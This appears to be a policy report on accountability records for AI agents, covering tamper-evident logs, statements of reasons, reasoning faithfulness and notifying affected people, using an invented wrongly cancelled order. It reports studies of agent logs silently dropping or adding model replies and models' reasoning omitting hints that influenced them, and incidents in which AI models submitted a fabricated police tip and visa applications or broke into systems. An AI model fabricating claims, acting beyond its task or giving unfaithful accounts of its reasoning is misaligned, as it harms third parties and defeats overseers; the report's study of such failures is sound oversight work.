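Zhao therefore wants operators to settle four things before anyone opens the records: the exact policy, the actions and dates it covers, the records needed and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The verdict can be that the records support the claim, contradict it, or are not enough to decide. Contradicting a claim is easier than supporting it, because one unapproved email is enough if the log of approvals is complete. To support the claim, an auditor needs evidence that no email is missing from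 the records, and the agent's own log cannot supply it.

The form of the approval also matters. In the example, the policy requires each approval to be recorded on a separate server and to name the recipient and the attachment. One email has only a click in the agent's chat window, so it contradicts the firm's claim. For another, the firm lost the server's log while moving its storage, so nobody can tell whether an approval existed. If our purchasing company used a button marked "approve changes", a click would not show that the buyer agreed to cancel this supplier's order unless the approval named the order and the amount.

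In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested logs from working coding agents. They made the software that runs one agent write false logs in 28 runs. In half of the runs, the software left out a reply from the AI model, and in the other half it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs.

They also found unintended gaps. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool request at a time. When the model sent several at once, the software rejected the reply and prompted the model again, but logged neither the reply nor the rejection. Replies went missing from the logs in this or a similar way in 19 of 28 runs with one model.

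Careful readers miss many such changes. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 logs and gave the originals and the altered copies to different readers. The best AI model flagged 49% of the altered copies and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered copies and wrongly flagged 10% of the originals.

Keeping a second log outside the agent's software worked much better. This log recorded the software's messages to and from the model, and the programs it started and files it changed, at two points the software could not avoid. A simple program then looked for anything that appeared in only one log. In the strictest test, with the rules fixed in advance, it found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. None of the 16 agent frameworks the researchers examined keeps a record that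 an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

The test tasks were coding jobs of at most seven minutes, so the 64 out of 66 may not carry over to a purchasing agent that runs for weeks. The method also depends on the operator keeping the second log honestly, which a complainant may doubt. Copies held by the model's provider partly solve this problem. The researchers retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls in one set of runs, and every copy matched the second log. Such copies could show what the purchasing agent read and decided, but not whether the cancellation reached the supplier.

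The supplier's order system is the obvious second record, but the supplier also has an interest in the dispute and could alter its records or discard an unfavorable one. A payment provider has less at stake. Zhao recommends naming a second record-keeper for every type of consequential action and routinely comparing the two records, so that the operator does not have to search for one after a complaint.

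Comparing a platform's reported numbers with even rough outside figures can expose errors. Trujillo and colleagues compared the platforms' user numbers with official statistics and found that YouTube had reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, more than the country's about 18 million residents, 8.5 million businesses and 2 million monthly foreign tourists combined.

### How people respond to record-keeping

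*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Fifty-eight said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them called the changes positive. One respondent said employees had become more careful when recording orders and customers' details.

Twenty-three others said that employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. One said that people had made mass changes to information so that it met their performance targets, then reversed the changes after the audit.

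A hash chain would expose that trick, because the changes and the reversals would both leave entries. This is a good reason to protect logs from tampering, even though protection cannot make them complete. A hash chain would not expose an employee who initially enters a flattering reason or who handles awkward cases by phone.

An agent's software can write most of an action record automatically, which removes many chances to alter it. But staff still write the agent's instructions and set its approval steps. A buyer who expects to be held responsible for every cancellation might give vaguer instructions, so that a bad cancellation looks like the agent's decision. The operator can make this harder by recording the instructions word for word.

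The survey cannot show how common falsified records are. The respondents came from an online panel, most had five years' experience or less, and they were describing their colleagues' behaviour. The questions were also not about AI agents. The survey does suggest that anyone designing a record should expect some people to work around it.

### Standards for agent logs

Standards bodies are still deciding what an agent's log should contain. According to Zhao, in September 2026 the international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the final-draft stage and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. The US standards agency NIST has a draft on documentation that covers datasets and models but leaves whole systems for later, so it has no field for an approval step.

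The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, is working on a draft called AIMS that sets seven minimum fields for audit records and requires logs that reveal tampering. The fields include the action the agent requested but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. An auditor with only those fields could learn that the purchasing agent had cancelled an order, but not which one. Guidance from OWASP, a software security project, recommends recording such details. Neither the drafts that Zhao could read nor the logging duty in the EU's AI Act specifies which records would settle a particular claim.

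*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), an early proposal to the IETF, deals more directly with the second record. In the proposed design, the user's software records the request and any approvals, the agent records what it did, and the outside service records what it received. All three records include the same trace identifier, so an auditor can join them. The proposal has no official standing yet, and its field names are placeholders.

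Kühlewind and Birkholz's sample action record is for a calendar booking. It identifies the action, the request behind it, the agent and the person the agent acted for. It also gives the time, the service, the operation, the chain of delegation and the permission in force. It has no field for the agent's reasons, the result or anyone else affected. The sample would help a user find out which of several agents booked the wrong flight, but the supplier would need the missing fields. They acknowledge that the design fails if a service refuses to record what happened, or if all the parties collude.

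### Privacy and retention

A complete record of an agent's work also contains detailed information about people. The purchasing agent's log shows what the buyer asked for and when, and may contain other suppliers' prices. An employer could easily use the log to monitor the buyer. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed practitioners, and only 18 considered the reuse of recorded data a concern.

Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest that the operator keep sensitive content and give the outside record-keeper only its hash. In a dispute, the operator produces the content and anyone can check that it matches the hash. A hash of something short, such as a price, is easy to reverse by trying every likely value, so the operator should add a secret random value before hashing. Services that see the same trace identifier can also combine their data about the user. To prevent this, Kühlewind and Birkholz propose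 using a separate identifier for each service, or encryption that only the auditor can undo.

The supplier needs only the log entries about its own order. An operator can share those entries without exposing the rest by storing each action as a separate record and controlling access to each record.

The proposal leaves the storage period to later guidance, but the DSA's deadlines are a starting point. An operator that adopted the DSA's six-month period for complaints and 180-day limit for complex disputes would have to keep the full record for about a year. The year should start when the affected person receives notice, since otherwise an operator could stay silent until the record was deleted. If a dispute is still open at the end of the year, the operator has to keep the record until the dispute closes. After that, it can delete names and messages and keep a reduced version for audits.

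### The record of the cancelled order

We need a few more invented details to write out a record for the 4,000-euro order. The supplier's order confirmation gave the delivery date as 09/06/2026, meaning 9 June, but the agent read it as 6 September. The company needed the goods by 11 June, so on the morning of 8 June the agent cancelled the order through the supplier's ordering system and withdrew the payment it had scheduled with a payment provider. Nobody at the supplier looked at the order until that afternoon.

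| Field | Entry | Could the supplier's records confirm it? | Could the payment provider's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action identifier | PA-000417 | Yes, if the cancellation message included it | No |
| Linked action | PA-000418, payment withdrawn | No | Yes, if the instruction included it |
| Time of action | 8 June 2026, 09:12 | Yes, from the time of receipt | Roughly, from the time of the withdrawal |
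| Time of record | Stored at 09:12; hash sent to an outside record-keeper at 09:13 | No | No |
| Operator and agent | The company; purchasing agent, version 3.2 | The company only | The company only |
| User and authority | The buyer's instruction, word for word; permission to cancel orders up to 5,000 euros | No | No |
| Action and details | Cancel order 7731, all items, 4,000 euros | Yes | The amount only |
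| Automation | A program noticed the problem and chose the response; nobody saw the cancellation before it took effect | No | No |
| Rule applied | Cancel goods due after the date needed | No | No |
| Facts used | Goods needed by 11 June; delivery due on 6 September | No; the confirmation contradicts the delivery date | No |
| Source of the delivery date | Order confirmation, "09/06/2026", with a hash of the document | Yes | No |
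| Affected third party | The supplier, with a contact address | Yes | Yes, as the payee |
| Effect | Order changed from confirmed to cancelled; payment of 4,000 euros withdrawn | The order | The payment |
| Time limit for undoing it | Unknown to the agent | The supplier can supply it: loading began at 14:00 | No |
| Challenge and outcome | Blank until someone complains | Yes, from its copy of the complaint | Only a later payment |
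| Keep until | 8 June 2027, or the end of any dispute | No | No |

The two outside parties could confirm most of what happened to the order and the money. Neither could confirm who authorised the cancellation, whether a person saw it first or which rule the agent applied. The company needs to record the authorisation and any approval on a separate server that the agent's team cannot edit. The hash sent at 09:13 would at least show that nobody rewrote the entry for the rule after the supplier complained.

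The supplier's copy of the confirmation is useful because it differs from the record. But a reviewer at the company may never see that copy, so the record includes the original text of the date as well as the agent's reading of it. If the file contained only "6 September", cancelling goods needed by 11 June would look sensible.

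## Giving reasons that allow a decision to be challenged

The supplier will never see most of the company's record of the cancelled order. It has to work out from a single message whether the company made a mistake and what to say in response. Platforms have written billions of similar messages, and the reduced copies in the Transparency Database give some idea of how much a reader can learn from such messages.

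### Ten questions about a decision

Brandes starts from four things that someone who wasn't there might want to do with the record of a decision: explain the decision, know how far it reaches, work it out again from the same material, or challenge it. The ten questions in the table come from these uses. Each question had to pass a removal test, in which at least one of the uses should fail if a record answers only the other nine. For example, a seller who doesn't know which rule the platform applied can't argue that the rule doesn't cover the listing.

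Brandes applied the questions to the database format, which has 35 fields, and then to 25 real entries, each from a different platform. The second column of the table shows whether the format has a place for the answer. The other columns count the entries.

| Question | Place in the format | Answered fully | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did someone assert, and who? | Partly | 7 | 18 | 0 |
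| Why was the matter not already settled? | No | 0 | 1 | 24 |
| What material did the decision rest on? | Yes | 7 | 18 | 0 |
| Who or what decided? | Yes | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Which rule applied, and how? | Yes | 7 | 18 | 0 |
| What was the result, where, and for how long? | Yes | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| What does the decision not establish? | Partly | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| What must stay true for it to stand? | No | 1 | 0 | 24 |
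| Can someone work it out again, and which parts not? | No | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Where and on what grounds can someone challenge it? | No | 0 | 0 | 25 |

A platform that removes a video under its own nudity rule has not established that the video is illegal, and the format has an optional yes-or-no field for whether it is. Reasons can also show what must stay true for a decision to stand. In one of the 25 entries, the platform told a host that it could return to short-term lets by updating its registration details, so the host knew what would end the restriction. Explaining why a matter was unsettled shows how firm the decision was. Only one entry came close to explaining this, by describing the user as "suspected" of posting prohibited content.

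The results on whether platforms explained how the rule applied matter most to anyone planning a challenge. The European Commission gives platforms up to 2,000 characters to explain why an item breaks their terms, and another 5,000 for the facts. Yet in 18 of the 25 entries, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule. Fifteen repeated the rule or category, described the process, or named no rule. The other three named a narrower rule but did not identify anything in the item that broke it.

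One entry shows that a short reason can be enough to let a developer challenge a decision. A platform removed a browser extension for requesting two permissions it did not use, and named both. The developer can check this in minutes, then either delete the permissions or point to the code that needs them.

That entry was the only one to pass a stricter reading, which requires the text to state a fact about the particular item. "Photo Quality Issue" passes the ordinary reading because it names a feature of the picture, but it fails the stricter one because the owner still doesn't know whether the photo was blurred, dark or too small. On the stricter reading, 24 of the 25 entries fail. Brandes adopted it only after reading 13 of them, and so treats the ordinary reading's count of 18 as the main result. Brandes had expected most entries to answer the question about the rule in full, so even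 18 was a surprise.

The 25 entries are a tiny sample from a database that listed more than 4.7 billion in mid-November 2026, and 23 of the 25 came from a single day. Each platform contributed one entry, so a national marketplace counted as much as Pinterest. The result therefore describes platforms and can't be turned into a share of all decisions. Even for platforms it is rough, because with a perfect random sample of 25, a result of 18 would fit a true share anywhere from about 52% to 86%. A language model graded the entries, a second reviewed the grades, and Brandes, who also wrote the questions, checked them. No independent person has repeated the grading.

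The largest limitation is that these are public entries, not the notices users received. The notices have to explain how to seek redress, so we can't infer what users were told from the 25 zeros in the last row. The missing reasons are more worrying, because a platform that had written a specific explanation for the user would have little cause to replace it with stock wording in the public copy, unless it contained personal data. That is an inference, and testing it would require a sample of real notices.

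### Catch-all categories and lost context

Platforms must also give each entry a category, but the category often adds little information. ITIF's *EU Should Improve Transparency in the Digital Services Act* (2025) covers 57.4 million decisions from 31 July 2024. Platforms filed nearly 90% of them under "scope of platform service", which fits anything a platform forbids. ITIF is a US think tank that objects to much of the DSA, but its count doesn't depend on its opinion of the law.

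In July 2025 the European Commission renamed the category "other violation of provider's terms and conditions". More than a year later, the category was still the most common in the Commission's totals for the previous 180 days.

ITIF wants the European Commission to abolish the category, separate illegal speech from harmful speech, record whether a platform acted on the law or on its own terms, and record whether the decision also applied outside the EU. The third request is mistaken because the Commission already requires platforms to state whether the item was illegal or against their terms, in a field separate from the category.

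Platforms may be choosing the catch-all partly because the categories on the list overlap. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) points out that anything a platform's terms prohibit is also a violation of those terms. A platform that removes a scam can therefore truthfully pick either "scams and/or fraud" or the catch-all, and no rule specifies which to use. The catch-all also has its own keywords for nudity and age restrictions, which overlap with more specific categories.

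Ranucci and colleagues also had an AI model, GPT-4.1, assign the categories to passages in 447 policy documents from 31 very large platforms and search engines. The model used the catch-all for 21.4% of its labels, often alongside a specific category. This is much weaker evidence than the list, because the one person who checked a sample agreed with only about 30% of the labels and 12% of the catch-all labels.

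An operator that offers its agent "business reasons" as a category alongside "late delivery" will have the same problem. It should require the agent to choose the most specific category that is true, and its software should reject "business reasons" unless the agent also gives a written explanation.

Even a specific category leaves out most of the case. In *Trading nuance for scale*, Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) analysed 439 million entries that eight social media platforms filed between September 2023 and January 2024. They found that platforms name the rule so mechanically that a reader learns almost nothing about the decision. More than 99% of the decisions applied uniformly across the EU or the wider European Economic Area. Decisions were faster when detection was automated, while those limited to particular countries more often involved people and took longer. They conclude that demands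 for speed increase automation and therefore the risk of missing context. Their data cannot show how often context was missed, because the database does not include the posts.

Groesch, Birrer and colleagues (2025), in *Big data, small answers*, used 3.52 billion entries to judge the database against its three objectives: transparency, scrutiny of moderation decisions and monitoring the spread of illegal content. They conclude that it falls short of these objectives, and that its design hinders them even before anyone analyses the data. They also suggest reviewing the objectives.

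The usual reply is that critics expect a public statistical tool to serve as a case file. The European Commission leaves redress options out of the database because only the recipient needs them, and platforms must remove personal data before filing. Researchers who need to see the moderated posts can apply for access under Article 40 of the DSA, although Ranucci and colleagues report that this route has been unreliable. Brandes accepts part of the reply and does not consider the missing route for challenging decisions a defect of the database.

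The reply justifies leaving out the route and the posts, but not leaving out the reasons. The sentence about the browser extension's two permissions contains no personal data. The European Commission also lists scrutiny of moderation decisions as one purpose of the database, and a decision is hard to scrutinise when its entry doesn't explain why it was made.

Operators of agents can avoid the argument by writing two texts from the start. The affected person gets a notice with the facts of the case and a way to dispute them. Any public entry can leave out names, prices and contact details, but it should keep the reason.

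### Why a filled field may hold no answer

One platform in Brandes's sample had put the word "VIDE", French for "empty", in the compulsory field for the facts. Another explained in its entry that the team did not know the content's date and had copied the decision's date so that it could upload the entry. A third listed five possible reasons for a single decision. All three entries were in the database, so they had passed its format check.

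A record in Brandes's own format can pass the format check with even less information. In the blank record that passed, all 19 fields meant to answer the ten questions were empty, and the rest were mostly identifiers, dates and terms from fixed lists.

Of the 164 copies with planted defects, the same check caught only the 51 that lacked a compulsory field. It missed 60 in which a field was present but blank, 23 that lacked a detail required for their type of case, and 30 that contradicted themselves, for instance by relying on evidence the record did not list.

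The 31% rate depends on how many defects of each kind Brandes chose to plant, and more deleted fields would have raised it. It therefore doesn't estimate how many bad records a format check would catch in practice. The useful result is which kinds of defect the check could not detect at all. Three further checks, written to look for blanks, missing details and contradictions, caught the rest.

None of these checks can detect boilerplate. The format came with five example records, on subjects from a labelling dispute to the approval of software. All five passed every check, although their instructions for challenging the decision came from a template and were identical word for word.

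Software can find such repetition by comparing records. Repeated wording isn't always a fault, since an agent that applies one fixed rule will produce similar sentences, but the facts in them should differ. If 10,000 cancellations have exactly the same explanation, a person should read it.

Brandes's grading rule is a good test for that reader. It treats text as generic if it would be "equally true of any decision of the same type and ground". An operator can apply the rule by attaching the explanation from one case to another. If nobody would notice the swap, neither recipient could have used the explanation to dispute the decision.

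The copied date also suggests that the operator should allow "unknown" in any field where it may be the truth, with a note of why the information is missing. A form that won't accept "unknown" encourages people to make something up, and an agent's software could do the same thousands of times a day.

### Causes and justifications

A person can ask what caused the agent to cancel the order and, separately, what entitled the company to cancel it. The cause was the misread delivery date. The company's justification was its rule about goods due too late, which does not apply because these goods were due in time.

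A decision can also have a valid justification that was not the actual reason for it. Suppose an agent rejects a job applicant because of their age, but the applicant also lacks a required certificate. The missing certificate justifies the rejection, yet the applicant still has a serious complaint. Platform records are of little help in such a case because, according to Papaevangelou and Votta, statements of reasons justify decisions without explaining how platforms reached them.

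Most disputes about agents probably need only the justification. In another of Brandes's invented records, a change was made before a medical study began, but a system applied a rule for changes made after the start. Although the decision was wrong, the record was truthful and complete. A reader could find the mistake by checking the listed dates against the stated rule, without knowing anything about the inside of an AI model.

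People can use the stated reasons to challenge a decision only if the record is accurate. Brandes, for example, rewrote a split vote about a label as unanimous, and a reader would have needed a separate log of the votes to discover the change.

The cause of a decision matters when someone suspects discrimination, when an outsider may have manipulated the agent, or when the operator wants to stop an error from happening again. The obvious way to find it is to read the agent's own account of its reasoning.

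### Whether a model's stated reasoning can be trusted

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call that reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. To test this, they often add a hint to a question, such as a remark that points to one of the options. If the model follows the hint, they check whether the hint appears in its reasoning. If it doesn't, the reasoning is an incomplete account of how the model reached its answer.

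*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Anthropic that tested two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, in roughly this way. For some kinds of hint, the models' reasoning was faithful as little as 25% of the time.

How often a model acknowledges a hint can depend heavily on the kind of hint. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles with hints to DeepSeek-R1, which acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. An operator that tested its agent only with harmful hints would greatly overestimate how often it acknowledges hints in general.

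Which text the operator keeps also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* reports that a search for hint-related keywords found the hint acknowledged in 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but 28.6% of their final answers. A keyword search is crude, because a model can mention a hint to dismiss it. But a gap of 59 percentage points is a strong reason to store the reasoning as well as the answer, particularly if the operator plans to base its notices on the answer.

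Two other methods test whether the reasoning affects the answer. One, which *Lie to Me* traces to earlier research on Claude models, is to cut the reasoning short, insert a mistake or reword it, and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the answer probably never depended on that part of the reasoning. The other is to measure the model's internal activity. A 2026 experiment did this and found that some models had settled on an answer early but kept writing reasoning as if the answer were still undecided.

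*Lie to Me* describes a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than similar models that do not reason first, though it used only one kind of hint, meant to test whether a model goes along with the user. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 date from early 2025, and today's agents run on much stronger models, so none of these percentages should be applied to a current agent. Puzzles and exam questions also differ from purchasing. Still, faithfulness varied with the model, the task and the influence, so an operator can't assume that an agent it has not tested is faithful.

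### Using the agent's account as evidence

An agent's stated reason is better evidence of what influenced its decision than of what didn't. A reviewer can check "I read the delivery date as 6 September" against the order confirmation. "I considered only the delivery date" is harder to check because it is a claim about everything that did not influence the agent, and the DeepSeek-R1 result shows that a model's failure to mention something is weak evidence that it had no influence. If a rival supplier's sales email was in the same mailbox, the reviewer should want to know whether the agent opened it, even if the reasoning doesn't mention it. Finding out requires a complete log of what the agent read.

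The operator can also run the experiment itself by giving the same version of the agent the same material in a test copy of the ordering system, with one thing changed. Suppose the agent cancels the order in 19 of 20 runs when the date is "09/06/2026" and in none of 20 when it is "9 June 2026". The date format is then almost certainly the cause. If the agent still cancels in half of the runs with "9 June 2026", something else is also causing cancellations and the stated reason was incomplete. To test for the rival's influence, the operator would remove the email and leave the date unchanged.

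Reruns are limited too, because they show what tends to drive the agent, which may differ from what drove it at 09:12 on 8 June. They need the original inputs and model, and the provider may have withdrawn the model by the time someone complains. They also take more work than a 40-euro order justifies. In small disputes, the operator can correct the facts and leave its auditors to investigate the cause.

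If the operator asks the agent to explain a decision after a complaint arrives, it should not present the answer as the original reason, because a model can write a plausible account of any decision, including one it has only just read about. A rule in US administrative law would suit operators. As Brandes summarises it, an agency may later elaborate on the reason it gave at the time but may not supply a new one. If the company discovers after the complaint that it also had too much stock, it may make a new decision, with a new date and a new notice, but it should not use the excess stock to defend the old one.

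### Two statements for the cancelled order

This statement would get through most format checks:

> We have cancelled your order because it does not meet our current purchasing requirements. We took all relevant information into account, including delivery details, and acted in line with our terms of purchase. Thank you for your understanding.

The notice gives a decision, a ground and something that looks like facts, but it fails the swap test because the company could send it to any supplier whose order it cancels. The supplier might guess that the price was too high or that the buyer had found someone else, but it has no reason to check the date on its own order confirmation. The company also doesn't say that software made the decision, so the supplier may assume that a human buyer has already considered the case and that phoning is pointless.

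A usable statement takes its facts from the action record:

> At 09:12 on 8 June 2026 we cancelled your order 7731 (all items, 4,000 euros) and withdrew the payment we had scheduled for it. An AI purchasing agent found the problem and made the decision, and no employee saw the cancellation before it took effect. We cancel goods that are due after the date we need them, which for this order was 11 June 2026. Your order confirmation gives the delivery date as "09/06/2026", which the agent read as 6 September 2026. If you were going to deliver by 11 June, the cancellation is a mistake. It is not a judgement on the quality of your goods or your reliability. You can dispute it by replying to this message or phoning the number below and quoting PA-000417. An employee who can reinstate the order will handle the dispute. It would help us to know if the goods are perishable or about to leave, and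 how long you can hold them.

The second paragraph is the most useful for challenging the decision. It quotes the date as the supplier wrote it and puts the agent's reading next to it, so the supplier can see the error without knowing anything about AI.

The third paragraph covers two of the questions that platform entries almost never answer: what the cancellation depends on, and which conclusion, one the supplier might otherwise draw, is wrong. The last paragraph is a request for the one fact missing from the company's record, which is how long the order can still be saved.

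The statement leaves out the buyer's name, the wording of the buyer's instruction, other suppliers' prices and the agent's reasoning text. The supplier doesn't need these to show that the date was wrong, and a reviewer can see them if the dispute goes further. Operators sometimes have a stronger reason to withhold information. If an agent refuses a refund for suspected fraud, a full account of what raised the suspicion would help fraudsters avoid detection. The operator can still state the fact it relies on, for example that the courier recorded a delivery to the customer's address on 3 May, and keep its detection method for the reviewer. An honest customer can then reply that the parcel went to a neighbour.

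Decisions that involve judgement are harder to write up, because no rule settles them. Suppose the agent had turned down the supplier's bid in favour of a competitor's. The statement should give the considerations that decided the choice and show how the supplier's bid compared: "We chose another bid because it offered delivery on 10 June and yours offered 12 June." The supplier can correct the date or offer a faster delivery next time. The company should be wary of adding that price played no part, because it doesn't know that unless it has rerun the choice with different prices.

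## Notifying affected people and handling their complaints

A clear notice about the cancelled order helps only if it reaches someone at the supplier who can still act on it. The operator has to find the affected person, deliver the notice, receive the complaint and have somebody review it. Platforms do this for their account holders, with mixed results. An operator of agents can fail at the first step because it may not know whom to notify.

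### Finding the person and reaching them in time

A platform can normally contact its account holders, but an AI agent's operator has that kind of link only with its user. Whether the operator can contact anyone else depends on what the agent did. If the agent placed an order, the operator has the supplier's address. If it submitted a form on a public website, the operator may not know who runs the site. If it posted about a named person, others may see the post without that person ever learning of it.

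The DSA doesn't require a service to notify people whose contact details it lacks. If rules for agents copied this exception, operators would not have to notify many of the affected people who have no other way of finding out. An operator should first have to look for a way to reach the person, and there usually is one. It can reply in the same email thread, write to the website's general address, or ask the company behind an ordering system to pass the notice on. If the action concerns a public post, it can attach the notice to the post itself. The agent can collect contact details when it acts, while it still has the page open. If every attempt fails, the action record should list what the operator tried.

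Notice can also arrive too late. Same-day notice, as under the DSA, is soon enough for a decision about a video but not for one about perishable goods. The operator should choose the method by how long the supplier has to respond, sending an email if it has a week and phoning if it has only hours or if nobody knows how long it has.

When waiting would do little harm, the agent can ask before it acts. On 8 June the company still had three days before it needed the goods. Asking "Can you confirm delivery on 6 September?" would have exposed the misread date before the agent cancelled anything.

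### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the model was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch. Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's account at length, adds that the model left the name and contact fields empty, as the form allowed.

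The police therefore had a message from an apparent witness who wanted a reply but gave no address. Nothing in it indicated that software had written it, or whose software it was. The site's server may have logged an IP address, but nobody had a reason to look it up. The tip went to spam, for reasons the police have not explained, and homicide investigators never received it.

Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was submitted, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. In its public statement, the department called the delay "unacceptable". According to the Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police had not known of the incident until then, and only afterwards found the submission in the website's records. They could not act on it until they were told, 81 days after the submission. They then confirmed that nobody had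 forwarded the tip and took the matter up with the company, whose representatives they met, as Rosenberg (2026) reports in *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police*.

The harm was small because a spam filter stopped the tip. If it had reached an investigator, the police might have spent days looking for a nonexistent witness, and they might have questioned a resident who fitted the description. That resident would also have been an affected third party, with even less chance of learning where the tip came from.

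Publishing a report does not replace notifying affected organisations directly. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) leaves out the names of the affected organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is reasonable, but an organisation could read about its own case without recognising it. Anthropic says it notified each government agency involved.

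Some of those agencies had waited longer than the police. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the State Department learned on 8 October that one of Anthropic's test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, one in May and 19 in August. The department had processed none of them.

Searching old logs is a slow way to find the people an agent has affected, and its results depend on what the searchers look for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which its models had broken into real systems. The first scan covered roughly 141,000 transcripts, the stored texts of model runs, but missed an incident from January because it left out a set of runs that also had internet access. The next search covered about 481 million transcripts,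 and a first filter picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review.

On 9 September Anthropic reported that this search had found no other cases of similar or worse severity. It discovered the false tip 19 days later. The discovery doesn't contradict the report, because Anthropic ranks the tip well below a break-in, but a police department may rank a fabricated witness differently. If an operator's form-filling tool creates an action record for every submission, the operator doesn't have to guess in advance which submissions will matter to somebody.

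The White House responded to these disclosures by demanding that all AI companies immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. Curi and colleagues point out that the statement did not specify the consequences for companies that fail to comply. It also did not define an incident, so it is unclear whether a wrongly cancelled order would count.

Operators have a reason not to tell strangers about mistakes, because doing so invites claims. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* describes a later move to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. That may encourage reports to the government, but it gives an operator no particular reason to tell the supplier.

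### Making an action traceable from outside

An operator will fail to notify some of the people its agent affects, so those people need enough information to find the operator. The table compares three ways to provide that information.

| Method | What it gives the recipient | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier: a code sent with each request to another system | Evidence that software acted, and whose | A public register that links codes to operators | People reading the message may never see it |
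| Named contact: the operator's name and a staffed address or phone number | Someone to ask | Room in the message or form | Does not identify the action |
| Reference number | The exact action in the operator's log | A known contact | Useless by itself |

The Philadelphia form had fields for a name and a contact. If the model had entered "AI agent operated by Anthropic" and an address there, a clerk clearing the spam in July could have asked Anthropic about it. With a reference number, Anthropic could then have quickly found the right transcript. The model's instructions forbade it to enter personal data, which was sensible but may be why the fields stayed empty. Such an instruction should exempt the operator's own details.

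An agent identifier would have helped the clerk less, because it is sent with the web request and not in the text of the tip. It would be more useful to the people who run the website, who could block agents from a murder tip form or, after finding one false entry, pull up everything that agent had submitted. The identifier needs a digital signature, since otherwise anyone could copy it.

Most operators should start by including a named contact and a reference number in every message. This requires no new technical standard, and a small supplier can phone the contact and quote the number. The contact should be a role, such as a disputes desk, so that it still works after an employee leaves. If an ordering system has no comment field, the operator can send these details in a separate message.

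Consecutive reference numbers create a small security problem, because a supplier holding PA-000417 can guess that PA-000418 exists. The complaints desk should ask for a second detail, such as the order number, before it discloses anything. Reference numbers also help against fraud. If someone impersonates the company's agent, the recipient can call the phone number on the company's website and learn that the action isn't in the log.

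A harder objection is that people sometimes have good reasons to stay anonymous. Tip lines exist partly for frightened witnesses, who might well ask an agent to fill in the form. In such cases, the operator can give a relay address that forwards questions to the user without revealing the user's identity. The recipient would still learn that software sent the message and could still object to it. Dishonest operators will leave out all of these details, so a message without them doesn't prove that a human wrote it.

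### What a complaint form has to allow

A person who knows about the action and has found the operator still needs a way to explain what went wrong. The European Commission's case against Meta, opened on 30 April 2024, was partly about this. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Commission's preliminary findings of October 2025 were that the forms for reporting illegal content on Facebook and Instagram had unnecessary steps and used dark patterns, which are designs that confuse or discourage people. The Commission also found that the appeal systems did not appear to let users add explanations or evidence. Ireland's media regulator had passed on dozens of complaints from users.

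Reviewing the same post again can correct a misapplied rule, but some disputes depend on facts that are not in the post. For example, someone locked out of a Facebook page may have needed to prove that the page was theirs, but they had nowhere to attach the proof.

Meta denied being in breach, saying that it had changed its reporting and appeal tools since the DSA came into force and was confident that they complied. The dispute ended without a decision on whether Meta was in breach. Under the commitments that became binding on 30 November 2026, people who appeal get a text field and can attach up to three files (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*). *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes a form for reporting illegal content that takes two clicks to reach instead of 11 to 20. Meta will also drop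 wording that urged people to consult a lawyer before reporting.

Meta has until the end of March 2027 to make the changes, almost three years after the case began. The Commission told Ströbele Romero that closing this part of the case is not a finding that Meta complies, and that it may open new proceedings. Other parts of the investigation, such as the one on misleading advertising, continue.

A text field is only useful if somebody reads it. Martha Dimitratou of Repro Uncensored, an organisation that tracks online censorship, told Ströbele Romero that it had documented more than 700 reports across Europe this year, and that account holders describe their attempts to get redress under the DSA as largely unsuccessful. The reports cannot show how often complaints fail, because the people who contact such an organisation are those with a grievance. But Dimitratou's demands are good ones for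 any complaints system. She wants Meta to explain who examines the evidence and what part automation plays, and to face clear deadlines for lifting unjustified bans.

An agent's operator should accept complaints without a login, in free text, with attachments, and by phone if time is short. The supplier would need to attach only its order confirmation, but it might still not complain for fear of annoying a customer. It has more reason to stay silent if the purchasing agent can read the complaints mailbox, because the agent may start to treat suppliers who object as unreliable. The company should keep complaints out of the material its agent uses to choose suppliers, and tell suppliers that it does.

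### Unfounded complaints

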